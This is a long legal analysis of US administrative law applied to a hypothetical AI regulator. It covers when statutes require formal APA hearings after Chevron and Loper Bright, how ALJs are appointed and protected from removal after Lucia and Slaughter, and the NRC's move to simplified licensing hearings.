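*Vermont Yankee* was about rulemaking, but in *PBGC v. LTV*, the 1990 pension insurer case, the Court applied the same principle to informal adjudication. Coffin's presumption does not conflict with either decision, because he was interpreting what Congress had required, not adding to it. But the two decisions make the trigger words far more important, because a court can't give a developer part of the formal procedure as a compromise. If the APA's hearing provisions don't apply, the developer has to rely on the regulator's own statute and rules, the short list of general rights in section 555, and due process.

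Due process could in theory still lead to a formal hearing, because the Supreme Court ruled in Wong Yang Sung's 1950 deportation case that a hearing the Constitution requires must be formal. Funk explains how an appeals court weakened that rule in 1991, after the Department of Agriculture barred Girard from government contracts for a year without a formal hearing. The court applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, found that he had received due process, and concluded that this made the 1950 rule irrelevant. Funk thinks this is a mistake, and the 1950 opinion supports him, because the Supreme Court asked only whether the Constitution required a hearing, not whether Wong's hearing was good enough. The same appeals court applied the 1950 rule again in 1998, in Collord's dispute over a mining claim, so a developer in its territory could cite either decision.

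### Letting the agency choose

The Supreme Court changed how courts decided this in *Chevron* (1984), when it told judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute that the agency administers. The phrase "public hearing" is very unclear, and the EPA soon took advantage of the new rule.

Under the federal hazardous waste law, the EPA could fine companies for violations or suspend their permits, and the company could then ask for a "public hearing". In 1978 the agency decided that these hearings should be formal because it would be accusing someone of breaking the law in the past, and the dispute would depend on specific facts. In 1984 Congress also let the EPA order the clean-up of leaks at certain sites, with the same right to a "public hearing". For most of these orders the EPA wrote looser rules. A company could file documents and speak at the hearing, but neither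 side could examine witnesses, and an EPA lawyer with no earlier role in the case would preside. If the order included a fine or suspended the site's authorization, the company still got a formal hearing.

Two waste companies challenged the looser rules in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1989), before the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against federal agencies. In a 1984 footnote, the court had endorsed a presumption like Coffin's. Judge Douglas Ginsburg abandoned that presumption, with the approval of the whole court. He wrote that after *Chevron*, a judge who presumes that "hearing" means a formal hearing makes a choice that belongs to the agency. But he suggested that an agency might not be able to read "hearing on the record" as allowing an informal one.

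Ginsburg then asked whether the EPA's choice was reasonable. He rejected its argument that it had to act quickly, because the senators it quoted had been worried about the years it took to regulate these sites, not about slow hearings. But he accepted that disputes over clean-up orders would mostly concern technical data and policy, where cross-examination adds little. The EPA also expected to save about half of its hearing costs. He acknowledged that informal rules could be a problem when the financial stakes were high and a trial would help to resolve the issues. A dispute over a large fine on an AI developer would be an example, if it concerned what the developer's managers knew.

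The EPA then did the same for water permits. After the Seabrook decision and similar ones, the agency had required formal hearings in its permit rules. In 2000, relying on *Chevron*, it removed that requirement. Dominion, which owned a power station at Brayton Point in Massachusetts, wanted to renew its permit to discharge warm water into a bay. It asked for the kind of hearing that the Seabrook opponents had won, but the EPA refused.

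In *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006), the First Circuit, which had also decided the Seabrook case, agreed with the EPA. Judge Bruce Selya relied on *Brand X* (2005), in which the Supreme Court had held that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading of a statute unless that court had found the statute clear. In the 1978 Seabrook opinion, Coffin had turned to a presumption only because he could find no sign of what Congress wanted, and Selya took this as proof that the statute was ambiguous. Dominion conceded that the EPA's new interpretation was reasonable, so the court had little reason to examine it closely. Selya added that he did not "disparage the soundness" of Coffin's reasoning.

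Dominion also argued that the Seabrook court had really been interpreting the APA, and agencies get no deference on their readings of that Act. Selya called this plainly incorrect, since the words at issue were "public hearing" in the Clean Water Act. Funk sides with Dominion, and he cites articles by William Jordan and by Thomas Merrill and Kristin Hickman that also object to using *Chevron* here. Funk thinks the Clean Water Act is clear enough in requiring a hearing, and that the unclear part is whether section 554 covers that kind of hearing. A court has to read both statutes to answer the question, so Selya's position isn't absurd. But Rehnquist's method was much closer to Funk's, because he began with the APA's phrase and asked whether the other statute matched it.

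### After *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Some herring fishing companies had sued because the federal fisheries agency required boats to pay for onboard observers, at up to $710 a day, although the fisheries statute did not mention such payments for their fishery. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is ambiguous. Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law".

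This removes the reasoning behind both EPA decisions, but the decisions may still stand. The Court's majority wrote that it was not reopening earlier cases that had upheld agency actions under *Chevron* (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The EPA's informal hearings on water permits and clean-up orders are therefore probably safe in the courts that approved them. A new statute for an AI regulator would not have this protection. Judges would decide for themselves what "hearing" means in it, and the D.C. Circuit could no longer leave that question to the agency.

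It is less clear what answer they would give. The First Circuit could return to Coffin's presumption for new statutes, since Selya gave it up only because of *Chevron* and *Brand X*. *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to an administrative law casebook (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026), describes *Brand X* as a major reason why several justices wanted to overturn *Chevron*, because *Brand X* let agencies reverse the decisions of appeals courts. An agency did so in the Brayton Point case. Roberts also allowed judges to give weight to an interpretation that officials adopted when a statute was new and have kept to ever since. The 1947 manual meets the first condition, but agencies have moved a long way from it. An AI regulator's first hearing rules could meet both conditions.

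Other laws give the presumption some support. When Congress wanted informal penalty hearings at the EPA between 1986 and 1990, it expressly excluded the APA's provisions, which would have been unnecessary if "hearing" alone meant an informal hearing. But courts disagreed about the question in those years, so the drafters may have excluded the provisions only as a precaution. Bremer's view that the 1946 Act recognised only one kind of adjudicatory hearing, a formal one, would also favour the developer.

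The regulator would also have good arguments for informal hearings. Rehnquist's insistence on the language Congress used is easy to extend to adjudication, and judges who have just overruled *Chevron* on textual grounds may find it attractive. Congress has also had decades of notice that the word "hearing" by itself often produces an informal hearing. If it uses only that word in an AI statute, a court could reasonably infer that it accepted that result. Funk observes that few scholars have defended the move to informal hearings, so the best case for it is still Ginsburg's point about cost and accuracy.

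No appeals court appears to have ruled since *Loper Bright* on the words in section 554 that trigger a formal hearing. The closest decision concerns a different limit on agencies. In spring 2026 an appeals court threw out an order of the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees disputes between employers and unions, because the board had used a single case to make a sweeping new policy. *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on agency power, quotes the judges as saying that some of the boundaries Congress sets for an agency "are procedural". A court that takes this view would probably not let a regulator decide how formal its hearings must be, but the ruling doesn't show which kind of hearing the court would choose.

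### Three ways to write the sentence

Suppose that Congress lets an AI regulator fine a developer for a deployment violation, meaning the release or operation of a model in breach of a statute, a licence condition or an order. The drafters are choosing between three versions:

- "The Commission may impose a civil penalty only after notice and opportunity for a hearing."
- "The Commission may impose a civil penalty only after notice and opportunity for a hearing on the record."
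- "The Commission may impose a civil penalty only after notice and opportunity for a hearing under section 554 of title 5, United States Code."

If the statute required only "a hearing", the regulator would probably set up a Type B hearing before an official of its own choosing. Due process would require substantial procedural protections before a fine, so the developer could expect a neutral decider and, in most cases, a chance to question the regulator's witnesses, but it would not get an ALJ. The first developer to receive a large fine would challenge this arrangement in court. It could quote the EPA's explanation from 1978, since a deployment violation is also an accusation about past conduct that depends on specific facts.

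The result might vary with the court. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, whose federal appeals court ruled for formal hearings on water permits in 1977. In 2017, according to Funk, it was also the only appeals court still resisting the use of *Chevron* on this question. A developer there would have a fair chance of winning. In the D.C. Circuit, which dropped its presumption in 1989, the odds are about even. The uncertainty is also bad for the regulator, because one loss could undo every other fine that it had imposed in the same way and that was still under appeal.

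The phrase "a hearing on the record" would almost certainly lead to formal adjudication, with an administrative law judge, a closed record and separation of functions. Even the judges most sympathetic to agencies have treated these words as decisive. The word "only" also matters because it makes the hearing compulsory. If the sentence read "the Commission may hold a hearing on the record", the regulator could decline to hold one, and by the 1947 manual's reasoning section 554 would not apply.

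Requiring "a hearing under section 554" removes any remaining doubt, because section 554 requires the procedures in sections 556 and 557. Both that wording and "on the record" also bring in section 554's exceptions, including the one for decisions that rest solely on tests. Drafters who want a formal hearing when a model fails a prescribed test should state that the exception doesn't apply.

Congress can also state that section 554 does not apply to a hearing, or let the agency choose by requiring "a hearing under procedures that the Commission prescribes by rule". Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, a Congressional Research Service report, expects that Congress may use more express delegations of this kind now that courts no longer treat a statute's silence as one. *Loper Bright* lets Congress give an agency discretion in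 plain words, so an AI regulator with such a delegation could choose informal hearings and probably keep them. A court would still have to check that the regulator had stayed within the delegation and acted reasonably.

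## How are the people who decide these cases chosen, and with what expertise?

The words "on the record" in a statute affect who hears a case as well as how it is heard. An administrative law judge (ALJ) normally presides over a formal hearing, while an agency can usually assign any other hearing to whichever official it chooses. The common defence of this freedom is that it lets agencies choose people with relevant expertise. That defence was fairly strong until 2018, when agencies gained almost as much freedom in choosing ALJs. The main remaining difference is that the law protects ALJs from the agencies they work for, and the Justice Department now says that the most important part of that protection is unconstitutional.

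### The ranked list

Until 2018, agencies usually had to hire ALJs from a list kept by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service. OPM ran a single examination for the whole government, open to lawyers with seven years' experience of litigation or administrative law. It tested and interviewed applicants, scored them out of 100 and ranked everyone who passed. An agency with a vacancy received the top names and generally had to choose one of the first three. Veterans got five extra points, or ten if they had a disability, and scores were close enough that those points could decide who reached the top.

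Agencies complained that this kept out subject specialists. The examination tested a general ability to run hearings and write decisions, so a lawyer who had spent twenty years on electricity regulation got little credit for it and might rank far below the top three. Some agencies avoided the list by recruiting ALJs from other agencies, often Social Security. These judges knew how to run a hearing but had mostly handled disability claims. The list's purpose was to make it harder for an agency to choose judges who would side with it.

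Bremer (2018), in *Designing the Decider*, reports that OPM also let agencies appoint ALJs only for hearings that a statute or regulation required to follow the APA. Twice an agency tried to appoint them without such a requirement. Both times OPM's predecessor refused, and Congress had to break the deadlock. So an agency whose statute allowed informal hearings would have struggled to hire ALJs even if it had wanted them. This is one reason there are few ALJs, separate from agencies' dislike of them.

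### *Lucia* and the 2018 order

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, of misleading people about how a retirement strategy he promoted, "Buckets of Money", would have performed in the past. An ALJ fined him $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. Lucia argued that the judge had no authority to hear the case because SEC staff had hired the judge, and the Constitution says that only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint "Officers of the United States".

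In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court agreed with him. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the SEC's ALJs take testimony, run hearings, rule on evidence and can punish people who disobey their orders. The Court had held in 1991 that Tax Court judges with nearly the same powers were officers, so these ALJs were too. Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official.

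The ruling made the ranked list look legally doubtful, because a department head who must choose one of three names on someone else's list may not be the one making the appointment. Less than three weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 13843, which took ALJs out of the competitive civil service and ended the examination for new ones. The only professional qualification it required of every ALJ was a licence to practise law. Agencies can add their own requirements, and they must follow veterans' preference only as far as is "administratively feasible". The order did not change ALJs' statutory protection against dismissal.

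In 2020 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed regulations to match the order, but it never finished them. OPM withdrew the proposal in April 2026 in *Administrative Law Judges; Withdrawal* (2026), explaining that the public comments were more than five years old and that agencies had already implemented the order. It said it would propose rules for administrative law judges later that year, as part of a wider overhaul of the rules for jobs outside the competitive service. Meanwhile, agencies were hiring under the order, and the older regulations had not been revised.

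An AI regulator could therefore advertise for a lawyer with a computer science degree and ten years of work on software disputes, and appoint that person as an ALJ. Before 2018 it could have done so only if such a person ranked near the top of the list. It still couldn't appoint an engineer who had never qualified as a lawyer. The change also has a drawback for the developer, because the official who approves the charges against it may now have chosen the judge as well.

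### Hearing officers outside the ALJ system

When the APA's hearing provisions don't apply, the agency decides almost everything about the hearing officer's job. Bremer studied a database, built by ACUS with Stanford Law School, that covers 524 hearing and appeal programmes. It lists 784 kinds of adjudicator, although the agencies had checked only 260 of those entries. The table gives some of her examples, with 2018 base pay.

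| Official | Type of case | Full-time adjudicator? | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard hearing officer | Civil penalties | Yes | A commander's military pay, roughly equal to civilian grades paying $75,628 to $116,181 |
| Administrative judge, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Discrimination complaints by federal employees | Yes | $63,600 to $116,181 |
| Board judge, Civilian Board of Contract Appeals | Disputes between contractors and agencies | Yes | $154,348 to $164,200 |
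| Deputy assistant secretary, Department of Veterans Affairs | Barring suppliers from government contracts | No | $126,148 to $189,600 |
| Chief financial officer, Peace Corps | Debts owed to the agency | No | $126,148 to $189,600 |

The Coast Guard's arrangement is the closest to what an AI regulator might set up for fines. One full-time officer or employee hears penalty cases under every statute the Coast Guard enforces. The last two officials in the table decide cases alongside their other duties, so they may have worked with the people whose decisions they are reviewing.

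Some agencies demand expertise. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission asks for specialised knowledge of civil rights law, and the contract board's judges need at least five years' experience of public contract law. But both requirements concern legal knowledge, which OPM's examination for ALJs could in principle have tested too, and neither covers science or engineering. General law doesn't require any agency to ask for specialised legal or technical knowledge.

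The agency can also supervise these officials through annual performance reviews, production targets and other forms of quality control, and it has some say over their pay rises. Bremer thinks such measures can make a decider more accountable, less independent, or both. For ALJs, Congress has settled most of this by statute. They are exempt from performance reviews, have a separate pay scale, and must receive cases in rotation as far as practicable, so that the agency can't steer a case to a friendly judge. A non-ALJ adjudicator at an AI regulator could have none of these protections. If the head of enforcement wrote the adjudicator's annual review, the adjudicator might find it uncomfortable to rule against the enforcement staff. Many agencies, but not all, have rules to prevent this overlap.

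### Patent judges and immigration judges

The patent office gets more technical knowledge by using judges who are not administrative law judges (ALJs). To decide whether a patent on a drug or a radio chip is valid, they have to work out what a skilled person in that field would have found obvious at the time. The America Invents Act of 2011 requires the judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to be "persons of competent legal knowledge and scientific ability", so the office hires lawyers with technical training, who sit in panels of at least three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and puts scientists and engineers on its boards alongside a lawyer.

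These judges aren't independent of the patent office's leadership, however. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that, because a department head appoints them, a superior in the executive branch must be able to review their rulings. The appeals court had tried to fix the problem by removing the judges' protection against dismissal. The Supreme Court instead let the office's director, a presidential appointee who need not be a scientist, overrule them. Political appointees can overrule ALJs too, so technical judges are no worse off in that respect, but a statute requiring expertise at the hearing doesn't guarantee it in the final decision.

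Immigration judges are also non-ALJ adjudicators, a result of the exemption that Congress wrote in 1950 and the procedure that replaced it. The immigration statute defines an immigration judge as "an attorney" whom the Attorney General appoints and considers qualified to conduct the hearings, and it doesn't mention knowledge of immigration law. A Justice Department regulation used to limit temporary judges to former immigration judges or appeal board members, current or former ALJs, and department lawyers with ten years' experience of immigration law. In August 2025 the department dropped those conditions, so any lawyer it approves can now serve for renewable six-month terms. The next month, the Defense Department agreed to lend up to 600 of its lawyers to serve as temporary judges.

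This change, made partly because of a huge backlog of cases, shows that an agency can drop a standard it set for itself once that standard becomes inconvenient. The patent office could not make the same change without Congress, because the statute requires scientific ability.

An AI regulator that didn't use administrative law judges (ALJs) could demand more technical knowledge than a law licence guarantees, and could appoint people who aren't lawyers. It wouldn't have to require technical expertise unless Congress put that requirement in statute, as it did for patents. Either way, its adjudicators would lose the protections ALJs have. Some proposals already call for special "AI Judges", whose required qualifications will matter more than their title.

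Even a good statutory standard might be hard to meet. The top salary in the table is $189,600, and people who understand the most advanced AI models can earn many times that from the companies that build them. Many qualified candidates will also have worked for one of those companies or a direct competitor, so some would have to recuse themselves from the most important cases. A regulator could avoid this by hiring an ordinary ALJ and giving the judge a neutral technical adviser, whose advice both sides could read and answer. That would cost much less than finding several people with both judicial and technical skills.

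### How an agency dismisses an ALJ

The Merit Systems Protection Board, an outside board whose three members decide federal employment disputes, must approve an ALJ's dismissal. The Eleventh Circuit described the procedure, set by section 7521 of title 5, in *Walmart, Inc. v. Jean King* (2025). The agency files a complaint, an ALJ at the board hears it, the board reviews the result, and the agency may remove the judge only if the board finds "good cause". A typical civil servant with tenure can also go to the board, but only after the agency has dismissed them. Section 7521 doesn't apply when an agency makes general job cuts or removes a judge for reasons of national security.

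Good cause is easier to show than it sounds. According to the court, an agency can remove an ALJ for misconduct, inadequate work, or refusing to follow the agency's policies and binding interpretations of the law. The board has said that making a large proportion of significant errors may also be good cause. An agency can't dismiss a judge for no reason, or because it disliked an honest finding about the facts.

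Between 2018 and 2021, immigration officers inspected 20 Walmart sites and found 11,103 violations in the forms that employers must keep to show that their staff may work in the United States. They sought a fine of about $24.2 million. Walmart asked for a hearing, which the statute required an administrative law judge (ALJ) to conduct, and the Justice Department's immigration review office supplied one. A family facing deportation goes before an immigration judge in the same office, who is less protected than the ALJ who hears a company's dispute over a fine.

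In June 2023, before the ALJ had ruled on the charges, Walmart sued to stop the hearing. It argued that the judge was too well protected from removal, not that she was biased or had made a mistake. The Attorney General could remove her only if the board agreed, and the President could remove the board's members only for specified reasons. In Walmart's view, this gave the President too little control over an official who helped carry out the law. A district court agreed and barred the department from continuing the case.

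The government at first defended its judges, but in February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it considered the restrictions on removing ALJs unconstitutional. JURIST's *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional* (2025) quotes Som Ramrup, of the ALJs' association, replying that the judges "are not at-will employees". In April the department told the appeals court in Walmart's case that it would no longer defend the protection. It asked the court to strike only section 7521 from the law, which would have left Walmart facing the same hearing before a judge the department could dismiss.

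The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, ruled in July 2025 that the protection was valid for the Justice Department's ALJs. The court emphasised that these judges only decide cases and don't make policy or investigate, and that the Attorney General can review any of their decisions. The appeals court that covers California reached a similar result for the Labor Department's ALJs in 2021.

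Other courts have ruled the opposite way. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, found the double protection of ALJs at the National Labor Relations Board unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Decision on NLRB ALJs Raises Constitutional Questions* (2025). A district court in Washington has since reached the same conclusion about the labor board's judges. According to a law firm's article published by CBIA, *Court Finds Administrative Law Judge Job Protections Unconstitutional* (2026), the second ruling would put the tenure of every executive-branch ALJ in question if higher courts uphold it. The labor board's judges do much the same work as the Justice Department's, so the different results seem to come from a disagreement about the Constitution.

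### *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, relying mainly on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same provision. Courts at first applied that decision broadly to independent boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

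In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the people exercising it on his behalf. The majority thought the Federal Trade Commission was clearly executive because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, under some 80 statutes. The majority therefore saw no need to decide exactly where executive power ends. It left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal.

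An AI commission with similar powers would almost certainly have members whom the President could dismiss at will. This would affect every type of hearing, because the commissioners have the final say even when an administrative law judge decides the case first. A developer that had fallen out with the White House, or was on unusually good terms with it, could expect the final decision to come from people whose jobs depend on the President.

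Whether the ALJ who hears the case first can keep any protection from removal is less clear, and Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief on Slaughter's side, calls it an open question in The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026). He sees a strong case for letting Congress protect ALJs, at least if the President can freely remove whoever appoints them. ALJs rank below the commissioners in *Slaughter*, and the Court largely left in place a 1958 decision that stopped a President from removing members of a commission that only decided claims. Estreicher also suggests a new court that would appoint and discipline all ALJs, though he isn't sure its own members could have secure terms. On the other side, he quotes Roberts's remark that an agency carrying out a law against private property "executes executive power". A fine on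 an AI developer would fit that description.

*Slaughter* may help ALJs in one respect. Walmart objected to two layers of protection, one for the judge and another for the board that must approve the judge's removal. If the President can now dismiss the board's members at will, which seems likely, only the first layer is left, and the argument that ALJs are beyond the President's control becomes weaker. But that layer would also protect ALJs less in practice, because their jobs would depend on a board that the President controls.

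### The immigration judges' appeal

The board has already shown how it might use that position. Two career immigration judges lost their jobs in February 2025 without being given a reason, and appealed to the board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*, the board's two members, both Republicans, ruled that the judges' civil service protections interfered with the President's authority over the executive branch. They reasoned that immigration judges use independent judgment and that their decisions become final if nobody appeals. Both are also true of most ALJs. The board limited its ruling to immigration judges, but an employment lawyer told Bloomberg Government that it would apply to all ALJs.

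The full Federal Circuit, the court that hears most appeals from the board, is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Members of Congress who support the judges argue in a brief that *Slaughter* concerned top-level officers and doesn't control a case about lower-level ones. They add that the board's reasoning has no clear limit and could be used to strip protection from countless other career employees because of the authority they exercise. Senator Van Hollen's office summarises the brief in *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*.

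Ricketts (2026) wrote *Quick Take* for an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, which she considers the best one available for persuading the Supreme Court to protect civil servants. Both judges are military veterans, and she says the evidence shows that the department mistook them for probationary employees. She also reads *Arthrex* as having in effect approved civil service protection for administrative judges. That reading is optimistic, because the Court in *Arthrex* chose a remedy that left the patent judges' protection in place but didn't rule that the protection was constitutional.

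Trial courts have been more sympathetic to dismissed officials than the board has. Ricketts reports that in October 2026 a district court ruled that the Justice Department had violated the separation of powers by firing Maurene Comey, a prosecutor. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that in December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit go forward. Other former immigration judges are bringing similar challenges.

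### What remains of the ALJ's independence

ALJs still have an advantage, but it's smaller than it was ten years ago and could shrink further. The removal cases leave in place the rules against performance ratings, supervision by prosecutors and private conversations about disputed facts. Those rules would help a developer most in routine cases, when no senior official cares who wins. In a case that the President or the head of the agency follows closely, the ban on performance ratings would do little to protect a judge whom they could quickly dismiss.

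If courts strike down ALJs' protection against dismissal, an ALJ at an AI regulator would be much like a non-ALJ adjudicator at a well-run agency. Congress would then have less reason to fight over the judge's title and more reason to write the other safeguards into the statute, along with any technical qualification it wants.

Until the Supreme Court settles the question, the protection gives companies a way to delay. Walmart asked for its hearing in November 2022. By July 2025, seven years after the inspections behind the fine began, the courts were still deciding whether the hearing could take place. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model could make the same argument about an ALJ, and AI models change so quickly that a delay that long might make the case pointless. A regulator that used non-ALJ adjudicators with no special protection would avoid this lawsuit, which gives it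 one more reason to prefer informal hearings.

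## What happened to hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether private companies may build and run reactors in the United States, and it can fine them or withdraw their licences. It is probably the closest American precedent for hearings about dangerous AI models. Its licensing hearings used to resemble trials, but the NRC has simplified them in stages since 1983, and its latest changes took effect on December 3, 2026. In cases about fines, the NRC still uses the older procedure and drops it only if every party agrees. If an AI regulator's procedures changed in the same way, hearings on whether to allow a model's release would become less formal, while hearings on deployment violations would stay much like trials.

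### Three judges instead of one

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licence ask for a hearing. The person asking is usually an opponent of the plant, such as a neighbour, a state or an environmental group. For reactors, the Act doesn't specify that the hearing be "on the record". Even so, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, once believed it had to hold formal hearings in all cases.

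In 1962 Congress let the agency replace the single hearing examiner with a board of three. One member must know how to conduct a hearing, and the other two can be scientists or engineers. The amendment set aside the APA's rules about who presides and who writes the first decision, but kept the rest of the formal procedure. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, the boards for decades held hearings much like federal trials, with discovery and cross-examination. So an AI regulator could have technical judges and still hold formal hearings if Congress wrote a similar exception.

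### The 2004 rules

The NRC first simplified hearings on licences for radioactive materials, such as those that hospitals use. It did so in some cases from 1983 and adopted a general rule in 1989. In 2001 it proposed simpler hearings for reactors too, complaining that formal procedures "all too frequently" made cases long and costly. When it adopted the rules in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), it added that most cases did not need the "full panoply" of trial procedure. It also expected a wave of applications for new plants, licence renewals and waste storage.

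Since then most licensing cases have followed Subpart L of the NRC's hearing rules instead of the trial-type Subpart G. An opponent must first file a "contention", a specific objection with reasons, and a board decides whether to admit it. If it does, the parties must disclose relevant documents without being asked, but they can't demand anything further from each other. Witnesses testify in writing. The board then questions them, and the parties may suggest questions. A party needs the board's permission to cross-examine a witness directly.

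Public Citizen, a consumer group, and NIRS sued a week after the rules took effect in February 2004. They argued that Congress had meant to guarantee formal hearings to people whom a reactor might affect. Judge Bruce Selya, who also wrote the Brayton Point decision two years later, upheld the rules in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States* (2004). He acknowledged that they "greatly reduce the level of formality" in reactor cases, but found that they met the APA's requirements for formal hearings because the APA includes no right to discovery and Subpart L allows cross-examination on the same terms as the APA. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a reactor "hearing" must be formal.

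So the NRC is not a simple example of an agency moving away from the APA's procedures. Some of what it gave up in 2004, such as extensive discovery, went beyond what the APA had ever required. Public Citizen says the challengers forced the NRC to make concessions, and NIRS points out that parties can still sue if the rules deny them a fair hearing in a particular case.

The simpler hearings were still slow. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes them as formalistic, long and costly even after the change. The NRC's model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but the average case took substantially longer. One cause was that boards generally waited for the NRC's staff to finish reviewing the application before hearing evidence, and cutting back cross-examination did not shorten that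 wait. Funk had found much the same with the EPA's penalty cases.

### Fines kept the older procedure

Under the NRC's *Selection of hearing procedures* (eCFR), an enforcement case goes to Subpart G unless all parties agree to a simpler procedure. The NRC's public guide, *Hearing Track Selection Under 10 CFR Part 2*, labels Subpart G "Most Formal". The NRC chose to keep Subpart G for fines even though, in 2004, it had been dissatisfied with formal hearings in enforcement as well as in licensing.

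Another 2004 rule suggests a reason. It let a board use Subpart G in a reactor licensing case if the dispute depended on a past event and the credibility of an eyewitness, or on someone's motive or intent. Enforcement cases often involve such questions, but licensing cases rarely do, and no board used the option in 22 years. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC proposed deleting the option, adding that Subpart L allows cross-examination where a case needs it. A dispute over whether an AI developer's managers honestly regarded a release as a "test copy" would fit the 2004 description well.

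The industry's interests may explain as much as principle does. A company waiting for a licence loses money until the hearing ends, so it wants a short one. A company facing a fine has no reason to hurry and good reason to want cross-examination. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, intervened on the NRC's side in the 2004 case. AI developers would presumably have the same preferences.

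Enforcement hearings also put little strain on the NRC. The agency took 71 "escalated" (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Many companies accept the penalty without a hearing. An AI regulator that issued thousands of fines a year might be less willing to hold full trials.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 rules

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to streamline its public hearings. It also set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing reactors running. The NRC concluded that its hearing schedule would overrun those deadlines in most cases, often by a lot. Congress had made a milder demand in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which gave the agency two years to finish hearings on certain reactor applications. Neither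 the order nor the statute set schedules for enforcement cases, and the NRC barely changed them.

The first changes concerned "mandatory" hearings, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for a new reactor even if nobody objects. These hearings used to come after the staff's review, to confirm that it was adequate (ExchangeMonitor, *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner*, 2026). In April, an NRC rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), ended the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings. In June the agency moved the hearings towards the start of the review and gave them the format of an informal meeting. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) calls this part of a "deregulatory sprint". The public can now speak earlier, but the staff's finished work is tested at a hearing only if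 an opponent contests the licence.

The rule on contested hearings followed in November. Boards must now start hearing evidence as soon as practicable after they admit a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, gives the details. The NRC aims to finish the most complex cases 262 days after it announces the chance to request a hearing, and the simplest in 147 to 162 days. Boards can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances", and they no longer have to hold an oral hearing by default. The NRC dropped a proposal to make opponents present more of their evidence at the outset. The first of the simplest cases should finish around the end of April 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the boards can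 meet these deadlines.

The words "on the record" still affect hearings on uranium enrichment plants. A separate section of the Atomic Energy Act requires hearings on their licences to be "on the record", so the NRC held them under Subpart G even after 2004. The new rule moves them to Subpart L. But in its March proposal the NRC kept an oral hearing for these cases unless all parties agree to do without one, and it kept the parties' right to file rebuttal evidence and proposed findings, explaining that the APA's formal provisions still applied. Opponents of an enrichment plant therefore keep guarantees that opponents of a reactor have lost.

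| Type of case | Before 2004 | 2004 to 2026 | From December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Subpart G | Subpart L, with an oral hearing unless all parties agree otherwise | Subpart L, with deadlines, and an oral hearing if the board wants one |
| Uranium enrichment licence | Subpart G | Subpart G | Subpart L, but it must meet the APA's formal requirements |
| Fine | Subpart G | Subpart G unless all parties agree otherwise | No significant change |

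The NRC has not weakened its boards in the process. In March it proposed that they handle disputes over licence transfers instead of the commissioners, because the boards are independent and have both legal and technical expertise.

### Differences between reactors and AI models

The NRC holds few hearings. It expects about 15 licensing cases a year to draw a hearing request and about a third of those, or at most five, to reach an evidentiary hearing. Before the new rule, applicants, opponents and the agency together spent $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or roughly $4 million for each of the 15. An agency can assign three judges to each case at that volume. A regulator of a handful of leading AI developers might have a similar number of cases, but one that also policed every company using their models would have more.

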